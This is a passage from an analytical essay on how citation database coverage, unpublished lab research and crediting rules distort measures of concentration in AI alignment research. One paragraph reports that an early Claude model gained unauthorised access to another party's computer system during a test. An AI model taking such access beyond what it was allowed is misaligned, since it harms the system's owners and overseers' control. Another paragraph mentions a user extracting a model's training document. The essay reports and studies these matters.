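We could estimate how much research goes unpublished by comparing the number of papers with the number of safety staff. Suppose the three companies had 150 safety researchers between them (an invented figure) and published 31 papers a year. The estimate would depend on how many papers each researcher would produce if the companies published everything, with joint papers divided among their authors.

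| Papers per researcher per year | Expected papers | Unpublished papers | Unpublished share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | None | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 44 | 59% |
| 1 | 150 | 119 | 79% |

All three rates are believable. Safety staff also test new models, build monitoring systems and write system cards, so they have less time for papers than university researchers do. The number of staff is uncertain too. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees left in the few months up to August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). If the three companies had 75 safety staff instead of 150, the middle row would have six or seven unpublished papers instead of 44.

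This method gives an upper limit on the number of unpublished papers when it uses the highest plausible staff numbers and output rate. It can't limit their importance, because a single unpublished training method could matter more than all 119 papers in the last row.

Company statements and reviewers' notes are more direct, but they cover only certain documents. For its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. This shows that at least five passages were withheld, but not how much research they contain. METR also remarked that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence in November. That remark concerns one assessment, on a subject where secrecy is commercially valuable, so it doesn't show that Anthropic withholds most of its safety research.

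In June 2026 The Information reported that the leading AI companies were publishing less of their research. If that's right, estimates based on papers from 2022 to 2024 probably understate how much research is unpublished now.

Findings that companies disclose late give a minimum for how much research they were keeping internal, because those findings must have been hidden earlier. For example, if a company with an embargo like DeepMind's finishes 20 embargoed papers a year at a steady rate and holds each for six months, about ten are waiting at any time. An analyst who looked back a year later could count those ten, but would miss every paper the company had blocked for good. The analyst would also underestimate the average delay, because work facing the longest delays wouldn't have appeared yet.

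Some disclosures come late because the company was unaware of the incident, not because it was keeping it secret. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described an incident from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system during a test. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

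Disclosures and redactions put the lower limit on unpublished research close to zero, while the upper limit from staff numbers could be several times the published total. The evidence doesn't justify choosing a single figure within that range.

### Influence without citations

Even a small amount of hidden research can have a large effect, because company researchers can put their ideas straight into a model that millions of people use, without needing outsiders to adopt them.

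Anthropic's description of Claude's character, for example, was shaping Claude's answers to people around the world before any outsider could cite it. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of this long document, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wanted the model to have. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had trained the model on it. Anthropic published a full version, which it calls Claude's constitution, in January 2026.

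Ideas can also leave a company with its staff. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Departing staff can't legally take confidential documents, but they do take their judgement about which approaches work. If a former DeepMind employee avoids repeating a failed experiment at Anthropic because of an unpublished DeepMind result, the original researcher has influenced another company's work without being cited.

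Citation databases understate the influence of some lab authors, especially those whose work goes into products instead of papers. Nobody knows how much this lowers a company's measured share, because nobody has observed how many citations the unpublished work would have earned. The loss is probably very uneven within each company, since a researcher who improves a model's safety may have no citations, while a colleague on the same model who is free to publish can become famous.

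## How does missing coverage change a measure of concentration?

A database can miss a large part of a field's citations and still give every group of authors the right share of them. If it missed half of each group's citations, for example, the shares would not change. The error in a group's share depends on how its *coverage rate*, the fraction of its real citations that the database records, compares with everybody else's.

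### Shares of groups

Suppose a group has really received a share *s* of all citations, and the database has a coverage rate of *c* for that group. The database then credits the group with *c* × *s* of all the citations that exist. To get the group's measured share, we divide this by everything the database records:

measured share = *cs* / (the sum of *cs* over all groups)

The following numbers are invented.

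| Authors | True share | Coverage rate | Recorded, as a share of all real citations | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 0.3 | 9% | 15% |
| Academic | 30% | 0.9 | 27% | 45% |
| Lab | 40% | 0.6 | 24% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 0.6 | 60% | 100% |

Independent and academic authors have equal numbers of citations, but the database records three times as many for academics. The labs' share is correct, even though 40% of their citations are missing, because their coverage rate happens to equal the overall rate of 60%. The database overstates a group's share if the group's coverage rate is above the overall rate and understates it if the rate is below.

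A correct share is therefore not evidence of good coverage. A group's share can also change even if its own records stay the same. If the database improved its coverage of independent authors from 0.3 to 0.9, it would record 78% of all citations instead of 60%, and the lab share would fall from 40% to 31%.

The measured ratio between two groups is their true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their coverage rates. For academics and independents, that is 1 × 0.9/0.3, or three to one, regardless of the labs' coverage rate. To recover the true shares, we can divide each measured share by the group's coverage rate, which gives 50, 50 and 67, and then rescale these to 30%, 30% and 40%. An analyst could make the same correction knowing only that the database covers academics three times as well as independents and one and a half times as well as labs.

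A database's coverage can differ greatly between subjects. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2018), in *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, compared about 2.4 million citations to 2,299 highly cited documents. Depending on the subject area, Google Scholar found 93–96% of the citations, Scopus 35–77% and Web of Science 27–73%. If two groups were equally cited, but one worked entirely in the area a database covers best and the other in the area it covers worst, the first group would receive 73% of the pair's recorded citations in Web of Science, 69% in Scopus and 51% in Google Scholar. But the coverage rates leave out citations that all three databases missed, such as links between forum posts, so Google Scholar's nearly equal split wouldn't carry over to alignment research.

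Errors in affiliations can also change the shares, though probably by less. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) looked at 200 institutions, using only journals for which the two databases had nearly equal numbers of papers. It found 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers in OpenAlex than in Scopus. The median institution had 1.7% fewer papers in OpenAlex, and the middle half of institutions ranged from 4.2% fewer to 0.2% more. If the total fell by 6.8% and an institution with a 10% share lost nothing, its share would rise to 10.7%.

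### When the citing works are missing too

A database can have a low coverage rate for independent authors even if it has a full record of everything they have written. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that independent authors get two-thirds of their citations from forum posts and one-third from papers, and that the database indexes the reference lists of 90% of papers and of no posts. Its coverage rate for independent authors would be 1/3 × 0.9, or 0.3.

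Now suppose half of the citations to independent authors are to works without a record. If the two kinds of loss are unrelated, the coverage rate halves to 0.15. In the three-group example, the independent share falls from 15% to 8%, while the academic share rises to 49% and the lab share to 43%. Giving every post a record would fix only the missing cited works, so the independent share would return to 15%, still half of the true figure.

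The result is worse if forum writers mostly cite one another. If 90% of the citations to independent authors came from posts, the coverage rate would be 0.09 even with a record for every post, and independent authors' measured share would be 5%.

However, multiplying the two losses can overstate the total loss, because a citation from an unread post to an unindexed post is affected by both problems but can be lost only once. In the example with a coverage rate of 0.15, the rate would be 0.3 instead if all the citations to unindexed works came from posts that the database didn't read. That is an extreme case, but forum writers who cite one another would produce a good deal of this overlap.

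In *A comparison of bibliometric indicators for computer science scholars and journals* (Franceschet, 2010), Google Scholar found on average 5.5 times as many papers as Web of Science, and 7.8 times as many citations, for 13 computer scientists at the University of Udine in Italy. Franceschet explains that the gap is wider for citations because they depend on both the citing and the cited works, while a count of papers depends only on the cited works. When both databases counted citations to the same computer science journals, Google Scholar found 3.3 times as many in one sample of journals and 4.9 times as many in another.

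If the losses multiplied, we'd expect Google Scholar to have found 18 to 27 times as many citations to the 13 scientists as Web of Science. The actual ratio was much lower, largely because Web of Science indexed many of their most cited papers. It had only 18% as many of their papers as Google Scholar, but journal papers made up, on average, half of a scientist's most cited work. So the losses compound, but less than multiplication would suggest when the database covers the most cited works.

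Missing citing works can also lower the citation counts of authors whose own papers are well recorded. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, tested what would happen if Web of Science contained no articles from a particular region of the world. For most regions, the proportion of uncited articles rose, because losing the region's references outweighed removing its own uncited articles. Leaving out forum posts similarly removes every citation that forum writers give to academic and lab authors.

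### Inequality between authors

The Gini coefficient and the top share depend on how citations are spread among individual authors. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources*, a study of biomedical software, uses the Gini coefficient to compare institutions. To calculate it without drawing a curve, we rank the *n* authors from least to most cited, multiply author *i*'s citation count by 2*i* − *n* − 1, add up the results, and divide by *n* times the total number of citations.

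Suppose five authors have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 citations. Multiplying these counts by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 respectively and adding the results gives 400. Dividing that by 5 × 200, the number of authors times their total citations, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40. The table shows how missing citations affect the coefficient. An author who loses every citation can stay in the calculation with a count of zero or drop out of it.

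| Missing citations | Gini, zeros kept | Gini, zeros dropped | Top author's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Half of every author's | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| All of those for the authors with 20 and 30 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 67% |
| All of those for the author with 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Half of those for the author with 100 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 33% |

If missing coverage lowers every author's count by the same proportion, measured inequality stays the same. Uneven loss can raise or lower it. Inequality tends to look higher when authors in the middle are missing and lower when the top author is missing. The Gini coefficient can miss a serious problem, because several very different losses leave it at exactly 0.40. The top share is more informative here because it changes in all three cases of uneven loss.

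Measured inequality between authors can also fall while the bias between groups gets worse. Suppose that the author with 100 citations is independent and the other four are academics. If the database misses the independent author's citations, the academics' measured share rises from 50% to 100%. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.40 if the independent author is counted with zero citations, and falls to 0.25 if that author is left out.

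Selective databases miss some of the most cited works. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar (2018), in *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, searched Web of Science and Scopus for 2,515 documents from 2006 that Google Scholar lists among the most cited in their subjects. Of the 570 in engineering and computer science, Web of Science lacked 11.6% and Scopus 2.5%. Most of those missing from Web of Science were conference papers. In the humanities, literature and arts, Web of Science lacked 28.2% and Scopus 17.1%. Across all subjects, the most common reason was that the database had added the journal or conference later without going back to index the 2006 volume.

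Missing a single work can greatly reduce an author's citation count. Frahm and Shepelyansky found a Gini coefficient of about 0.8 for the citations to a leading scientist's own articles, with the top 10% of articles receiving about 70% of the citations. A database could miss dozens of such a person's minor posts with little effect on the total, but missing one famous post could remove most of it. Nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens is the sort of work whose omission could have this effect.

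### Authors with no recorded citations

If a fraction *z* of authors have no recorded citations and the Gini coefficient among the rest is *G*, the coefficient for everybody is *z* + (1 − *z*)*G*. In the five-author example, when the two authors in the middle have no recorded citations, *z* is 0.4. The coefficient among the other three is also 0.4, so the coefficient for all five is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64.

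Dropping authors from a small group also lowers the maximum possible Gini coefficient. *Indicators of the Interdisciplinarity of Journals* (2010) gives this maximum as (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.80 for five authors and 0.67 for three. Dividing each group's coefficient by its maximum makes the two groups easier to compare. The result is 0.50 for the full group of five and 0.60 for the three remaining authors, so dropping the middle authors raises the corrected measure of inequality. The correction hardly matters for a field with thousands of authors.

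Whether researchers with zero citations appear in the data often depends on how the analyst collects it. An analyst who looks up each name on a list of known alignment researchers will find them, but one who starts with the citations in a database will miss anyone the database doesn't credit. Kozlowski and colleagues compared similar approaches for Web of Science articles published since 1980. When they started with all the articles from a given year and followed later citations to them, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 with uncited articles included, and from 0.45 to 0.60 without them.

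The choice even changed the direction of the trend. Between 1980 and 2020, inequality fell by 5–8% when Kozlowski and colleagues included uncited articles, but rose by 4–7% when they started from reference lists, which leave those articles out. Excluding self-citations, the proportion of articles still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Under the rule for zeros, this change alone would have lowered the overall Gini coefficient from 0.70 to 0.60 if the coefficient among cited articles had stayed at 0.55. The measured decline was smaller, but it came from a core set of journals that had fewer uncited articles to begin with.

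Other studies also find that uncited work strongly affects measures of concentration. *Stakes are higher, risk is lower* (2018) reports that the rank correlation between a journal's Gini coefficient and its percentage of uncited papers was 0.94 in sociology, 0.82 in psychology and 0.71 in neuroscience. *The Memory of Science* (2016) concludes that the disappearance of uncited papers is enough to explain why citation inequality has fallen.

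Kozlowski and colleagues argue for including uncited articles because journals accepted them and they are part of the scholarly record. That argument is weaker for forum posts, which no editor had to accept. For authors, it seems best to keep genuine zeros and treat missing data differently. If someone has citations that the database missed, a zero is wrong, but dropping the person doesn't recover the true distribution either. An analyst could report the results with these authors counted as zeros and with them dropped, along with the number of authors who had no record in the database.

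### Why small counts behave differently

Equal proportional loss leaves the Gini coefficient exactly unchanged only if citations can be divided. Suppose ten authors have one citation each, so the coefficient is 0. If a database loses half of the citations, five authors have one and five have none, and the coefficient rises to 0.5. If each author had 100 citations and every citation had a 50% chance of going missing, the coefficient would typically be only about 0.05. Random losses tend to even out for authors with many citations but can leave those who have only one or two with none.

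Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) used simulations to study this problem in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*. They divided hypothetical articles into four tiers. Throughout, a new citation was 64 times more likely to go to a particular article in the top 1% than to one in the bottom 70%. The numbers of articles and citations followed the real totals in Web of Science from 1996 to 2014, and as they grew, the Gini coefficient fell. An analyst would have concluded that attention was spreading out, even though the simulated authors were still choosing what to cite in the same way.

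The problem is serious when most counts are close to zero. Articles in mathematics and computer science received an average of 1.4 citations from the same broad field within two years. Young preprints with incomplete records could easily have counts this low. The percentage of articles with at least one citation was the measure most affected. The percentage of articles that account for the top 20% of citations was much more reliable, except in the humanities, where citations were very scarce.

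Kim and colleagues corrected for changing totals by repeatedly drawing random samples of articles and citations from each later year, with the same totals as the first year, and averaging the results. Most of the apparent decline in inequality disappeared. This casts doubt on similar findings from longer periods, such as Larivière, Gingras and Archambault's (2008) finding, in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, that citations were becoming more dispersed.

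Kozlowski and colleagues still consider the decline real, and their position can be reconciled with that of Kim and colleagues. A growing number of citations can leave fewer articles uncited, which makes the distribution of citations more equal even if researchers choose what to cite in the same way as before. Kim and colleagues want to measure those choices, but the distribution also matters for questions about who receives recognition.

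The sampling method would also help compare two databases. Google Scholar would tend to give a lower Gini coefficient than Web of Science for the same alignment researchers simply because it records more citations. An analyst could keep the list of researchers fixed and randomly discard Google Scholar citations until the totals matched. Any clear difference that remained would come from which citations Web of Science misses rather than how many.

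Which authors a study includes can matter as much as which database it uses. Sun, Caccioli and Livan, in *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers*, also used Web of Science, but compared authors only with others who started publishing in the same year. Inequality fell among those who started between 1986 and 2003, then rose among later starters. Nielsen and Andersen had earlier studied authors of all ages and found that the most cited 1% received a growing share of citations. Sun and colleagues restricted their rankings to authors who published in both the first and second five years of their careers, which left only about 20% of them.

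### What changes when researchers switch databases

Few studies seem to calculate the same citation Gini coefficient in two databases, but Meho and Rogers (2008) published the counts needed to do it in *Citation Counting, Citation Ranking, and h-Index of Human-Computer Interaction Researchers*. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for citations to 1,440 works by 22 researchers in that field. They included citations to works that the databases didn't index, so the counts differ mainly because of missing citing works. Of the 7,439 citing documents they found, Scopus had 93% and Web of Science only 54%.

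In one study, switching from Web of Science to Scopus raised researchers' citation counts by between 55% and 140%, but the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For the ten most cited researchers, the published counts give a Gini coefficient of 0.16 in both databases. The gap between some pairs of researchers changed much more. Yvonne Rogers, one of the study's authors, had 32% more citations than Steve Benford in Web of Science, but only 4% more in Scopus.

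Franceschet similarly found a rank correlation of 0.92 between Google Scholar and Web of Science, despite the nearly eightfold difference in citations. This is encouraging if the goal is only to rank authors with similar publishing habits. But the 22 researchers all belonged to one British project, and the 13 computer scientists worked in one department. Coverage rates are much more likely to differ between professors and forum writers.

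Publishers are a better example of what can happen when coverage rates differ between groups. In *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (2024), van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière calculated the five largest publishers' share of journal articles in three databases.

| Database | Earlier share | Share in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 35% (1980) | 59% |
| Dimensions | 54% (1997) | 37% |
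| OpenAlex | 55% (1997) | 38% |

In Web of Science, the big publishers appear to have become more dominant, while in the two broader databases they appear to have lost share since the late 1990s. The main difference is that Web of Science leaves out many small publishers' journals, which makes the total smaller and the big publishers' share of it larger.

The share formula gives a rough estimate of how uneven coverage is. In 2021 the ratio of big publishers' articles to everyone else's was 59 to 41 in Web of Science and 38 to 62 in OpenAlex. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that, if we treat OpenAlex as complete, Web of Science was about 2.3 times as likely to include an article from a big publisher as one from any other publisher. Coverage varied less among Meho and Rogers's 22 researchers, where the best and worst covered differed by a factor of about 1.5, taking Scopus as the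 standard.

These are shares of articles, so they don't show how citations were distributed. The small publishers' articles may have few citations, in which case leaving them out would change citation shares much less. But van Bellen and colleagues point out that Web of Science selects journals partly by how often journals it already covers cite them. A community whose members mostly cite one another would struggle to meet that standard, however influential its work was within the community.

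### Adding unpublished lab research

The share formula corrects for citations that exist but aren't in the database. It can't correct for unpublished lab research, because hardly anyone outside the lab can cite it. A different calculation shows how important this research would have to be to change the overall result.

Suppose unpublished lab research accounts for a fraction *u* of all influence on the field, and labs hold a share *v* of the rest. Their total share is then *u* + (1 − *u*)*v*. If *v* is 40%, as in the invented example, their total share varies with *u* as follows.

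| Unpublished lab research as a share of all influence | Labs' total share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 70% |

Labs would hold more than half of all influence if *u* were above about 17%. *u* is unknown, and staff numbers and redactions put only very loose limits on it.

The calculation also combines a share of citations, the 40%, with a share of influence, *u*, and influence has no agreed unit. An unpublished training method that affects millions of users has no obvious equivalent in citations. The formula can therefore be used to test how a conclusion would change under different assumptions, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the labs' real share.

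The formula also credits labs with all the influence of their unpublished work, although some of that work builds on ideas from academic and independent authors. If a quarter of that influence belonged to them, the labs' share in the 20% row would fall from 52% to 47%.

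## Do the gaps favour academic and lab-affiliated authors?

Missing coverage favours academic or lab authors only if a database records a larger fraction of their citations than of other people's. Nobody seems to have measured these coverage rates for alignment researchers, so the evidence is indirect. The case for such a bias is strongest when comparing university researchers who publish experiments with independent authors who write theory on forums. It is much weaker for labs, because in 2025 OpenAlex credited Anthropic with no papers.

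### Who writes on the forum

Kirchner and colleagues listed the most prolific authors in each of their five clusters of Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers. Because they counted articles rather than citations, their lists show whose work a database misses when it leaves out the forum, but not how many citations it misses.

| Cluster | Main outlet | Articles | Most prolific author | Top five authors' total, relative to the cluster |
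|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Forum | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | 45% |
| Agent alignment | arXiv | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | 29% |
| Value alignment | Forum | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | 25% |
| AI governance | Forum | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | 18% |
| Tool alignment | arXiv | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | 13% |

The last column adds up the five authors' individual counts, so it counts an article twice if two of them wrote it together. This probably exaggerates concentration most in the arXiv clusters, where joint papers are more common.

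Kirchner and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient for each cluster, but published the results only as a bar chart without the numbers. They conclude that a few people wrote a disproportionate number of the articles on alignment foundations, which fits the 45% in the table. But authorship isn't always more concentrated on forums than on arXiv. The top five authors account for a smaller share of the articles on AI governance, which are mostly on the forum, than of those on agent alignment, which are mostly on arXiv.

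Authors' affiliations partly support the claim that the gaps favour academics. The four most prolific authors on agent alignment (Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell) were all professors at Berkeley. In alignment foundations, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski worked for MIRI, John Wentworth was independent, and "Diffractor" is a pseudonym. A database that covers arXiv but not the forum would favour the Berkeley professors over these four foundations authors.

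However, Armstrong, who wrote the most in each of the two largest forum clusters, spent much of the period at the University of Oxford. The top five for value alignment also include Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who all worked at OpenAI or DeepMind for part of the period. Leaving out the forum therefore undercounts the work of some academic and lab authors too, so where people publish seems to matter more than who employs them.

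Coverage also varies among academics. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that OpenAlex more often lacks the reference lists of articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for both institutional prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references in OpenAlex. If researchers at less prestigious universities often cite one another, they lose more citations than researchers at more prestigious ones. This finding may not apply well to alignment research, because the differences were mainly associated with the journals' prestige and most alignment papers aren't in journals.

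### A bibliography built around organisations

Bias can also enter before anyone looks up a citation, when an analyst decides which papers belong to the field. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's 2020 TAI Safety Bibliographic Database is an early example. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Riedel and Deibel included work that was written for researchers and directly motivated by the safety of transformative AI. They left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern. They didn't require peer review, but included blog posts only if they were already notable. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of traditionally formatted work since 2016 from 17 organisations with a safety focus, including DeepMind, OpenAI and several university centres. This came to about 360 items. They collected about 570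 other items less systematically, including older work, blog posts and papers from other organisations.

Most of their analysis used only the 360 items. They could ask an organisation for a list of its publications, but usually had to search review articles for everyone else's papers. Their counts of technical safety research show how much restricting the analysis to those items mattered.

| What the count includes | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
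|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers and web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Papers from outside the safety organisations rose from 19 to 32, and the safety organisations' share of papers fell from 79% to 61%. Riedel and Deibel had no convincing explanation for the drop in the organisations' output, though some recent papers may not have reached the organisations' own lists yet. The increase when web content is included is also hard to interpret because they chose blog posts haphazardly, so it doesn't show that research moved to blogs. Still, an analyst could have used the same database to report either a shrinking or a growing field, depending on whether they counted web content.

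In the comments, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, objected that the database was biased towards large organisations. It included AugMix, a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another 2019 paper that also had Hendrycks as first author. That paper introduced a test of how well classifiers cope with common kinds of image corruption. It had four times as many citations as AugMix and would easily have topped the 2019 list. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind, and he worried that this kind of bias mostly hurt junior PhD students.

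Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, and that small organisations were better at answering emails. But Riedel agreed that unaffiliated researchers were hard to track and that this was unfair. Other search methods had found too few new papers per hour of work.

They also disagreed about the inclusion rule. Steinhardt pointed out that the database covered DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness fairly fully but left out very similar papers from Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon, even though some of the DeepMind papers built on them. Riedel added the missing papers, but expected a stricter review to remove them later along with most of DeepMind's. Steinhardt also warned that judging papers by their motivation could mean relying on an organisation's brand, and Riedel accepted that this could add to the bias. Steinhardt suggested including early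 papers that had started important lines of safety research. Riedel liked the idea but, as a non-expert working on a side project, couldn't tell which papers those were.

I think Steinhardt's example is convincing, but it doesn't support the claim that academics benefit. Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the Kolter group was also at a university, so the rule favoured safety organisations over other academics. The paper was missing from Riedel and Deibel's list, not from the citation database. They took their citation counts from Google Scholar, which had a record of the paper and its many citations.

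Analysts still often start from organisations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included 35 labs in their 2026 comparison, ranging from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apart Research to Google and OpenAI. But they chose individual authors from the references in earlier work, so someone who works alone could be included only if that work had cited them.

### Labs that drop out of the data

The clearest evidence against the claim about labs comes from Strauss and colleagues, who compared AI companies with six universities and found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex. Using OpenAlex alone would have put Anthropic's share at zero, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. In the combined data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities.

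OpenAlex probably had records for many of Anthropic's papers, because it covers nearly all of arXiv and Anthropic's staff often post there, but it may not have linked those records to Anthropic. OpenAlex identifies institutions through ROR, a registry of research organisations, so a young company could be missing from its institutional data even if its papers aren't. In that case, Anthropic's researchers could still get citations on their own profiles while the company got none. Research that Anthropic published only on its website would be missing from both the researchers' profiles and the institutional data.

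Strauss and colleagues' correction may have gone too far in the labs' favour. They added research posts from two companies' websites but nothing similar from the universities. They also filled in missing citation counts from other sources. If OpenAlex records 60% of a paper's citations and another source records 90%, a lab paper with a count from the other source would look 1.5 times as influential as an equally cited university paper. (These percentages are invented.)

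This can't explain the whole lead, because Google DeepMind's papers came from OpenAlex, as the universities' did, and its safety research still had more citations than any university's. For generative AI research in general, the five companies had 119,845 citations to 1,527 papers, or about 78 per paper, while the universities had 78,858 citations to 3,578 papers, or about 22 per paper. These figures divide credit among co-authors. The labs' lead therefore seems real, although its size depends on how the analyst repairs the data.

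Coverage also differs between labs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* collected 86 research posts from Anthropic's blog and 59 from OpenAI's, but 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. Some of the posts accompany papers, but a database designed for papers probably still misses more research from a company that presents its work mainly in blog posts.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It included papers that a company's website linked to, and arXiv papers whose first author worked for the company and whose title contained certain keywords. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies* estimated that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. The team replied that most of the missing papers had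 neither a matching title nor a link on DeepMind's site.

The team had also included Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", a series of informal notes, because Anthropic called them a paper on its website. They said they would rather let each company decide what counted as a paper than judge this themselves. That is consistent in one sense, but it favours companies that use the word "paper" loosely. Comparable notes from DeepMind's researchers could be left out because DeepMind called them blog posts.

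All of these comparisons also leave out unpublished lab research, so the labs' real share could be higher than even Strauss and colleagues found.

### How crediting rules change the ranking

Even when the data include every paper, analysts have to decide which organisation gets credit for each one. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* applies two rules to the same conference papers. The first credits only the organisation that led each paper, which puts MATS first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. The second credits an organisation with every paper that has at least one author affiliated with it. Companies dominate this ranking, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

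The first rule is strict about companies. One DeepMind co-author on a team of university researchers doesn't make DeepMind the lead organisation. DeepMind led about 39% of the papers its staff worked on, so the rule doesn't credit it with most of its work at these conferences. A fellowship programme, however, counts as the host even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The rule was also more lenient with Mila than with companies, crediting it with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

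Suppose a paper with 100 citations has five authors. The first is a MATS fellow, two are at Berkeley and two are at Google DeepMind.

| Rule | MATS | Berkeley | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lead organisation gets credit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Every organisation gets full credit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Organisations share the credit equally | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Authors share the credit equally | 20 | 40 | 40 |

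ETO gives every organisation full credit, Riedel and Deibel divided credit equally between organisations, and Strauss and colleagues divided it between authors, so their results can differ even for the same papers. None of these rules is simply correct. Counting lead organisations shows who probably did most of the work, while counting any affiliation shows how widely a lab's staff collaborate and mentor.

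MATS's first place seems to contradict the claim that independent authors stay outside the formal literature. Its fellows count as independent here, and many reach the biggest conferences. According to MATS, its summer 2024 group contributed to a paper on AI debate that won a best paper award at ICML that year. But fellows have mentors and funding, and often co-authors at labs, so their success is weak evidence of how someone without those connections would do.

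The ranking isn't much help for comparing universities with labs, because it covers a chosen list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and most of the papers have no confirmed link to any of them. Five of nine papers had such a link in 2019, and 150 of 954 did in 2026. Many of the others presumably come from ordinary university departments, which can produce a large share of safety research without appearing in the ranking. The analysis also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations with the organisations it tracks.

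### ETO's changing leaders

ETO's rankings include ordinary universities. ETO has published three sets of results for overlapping periods, and a different organisation led each time among the most cited tenth of articles.

| Years covered | Most articles | Most highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | American universities, including Carnegie Mellon | Google |
| 2018–2023 | Google | Carnegie Mellon |
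| 2019–2024 | Carnegie Mellon | Tsinghua |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the second from its follow-up analysis, and the third from its current figures. Between the second and third rows, Google fell from first to seventh by number of articles. Each period shares five of its six years with the next, so changes in research alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

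ETO changed its data in the meantime. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for matching authors to organisations, which added three million affiliations but lowered some publication counts by correcting errors. ETO also removed Web of Science as a source and lost about 7% of its publications, though it found the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the figures for 2019 to 2024 use the new affiliations. Rapid growth in Chinese research probably helped Tsinghua, but better matching seems more likely to explain much of Google's fall.

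Ranking organisations by number of articles also leaves out how often those articles are cited. Google's 119 highly cited articles average 540 citations each, or about 64,000 in total. Tsinghua's 145 average 163, or about 24,000. Among the ten organisations in the current list of highly cited articles, Google would rank first by total citations and Tsinghua seventh. A company's rank relative to universities can therefore depend on the measure used, even when coverage is the same.

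Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among ETO's ten companies with the most safety articles. Their absence is not strong evidence of missing data, because both publish relatively few papers and the tenth company, Baidu, has 76 articles. They might have missed the top ten even with perfect records. Ranking companies by number of articles is a poor way to find a lab whose influence comes from a few very well-known papers.

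ETO's data have gaps that affect labs. ETO's *Documentation* for its corpus describes articles as works in journals, preprint servers and similar venues, which would exclude most forum posts and web articles. The corpus also leaves out research that was never made public. It doesn't combine an organisation's divisions, so it can count "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" separately. An organisation without a ROR identifier has no recorded type, so ETO may not recognise it as a company.

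ETO's broad definition of safety research probably helps universities. It includes unwanted bias and explainability as well as alignment, and Strauss and colleagues found that among the institutions they studied, only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. In tests, about 27% of the articles that ETO's classifier labelled as safety research were false positives, and it missed about 20% of the real ones. If most false positives come from general machine learning, they would favour whoever publishes the most papers of any kind.

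Independent authors can hardly appear in these rankings. If no source lists an affiliation for an author, ETO leaves the organisation blank. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, its public dashboard, explains that articles without affiliations still count towards a field's total but may be missing from the tables of organisations. Readers therefore can't tell an author with no employer from a professor whose university is missing from the data.

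### Missing affiliations

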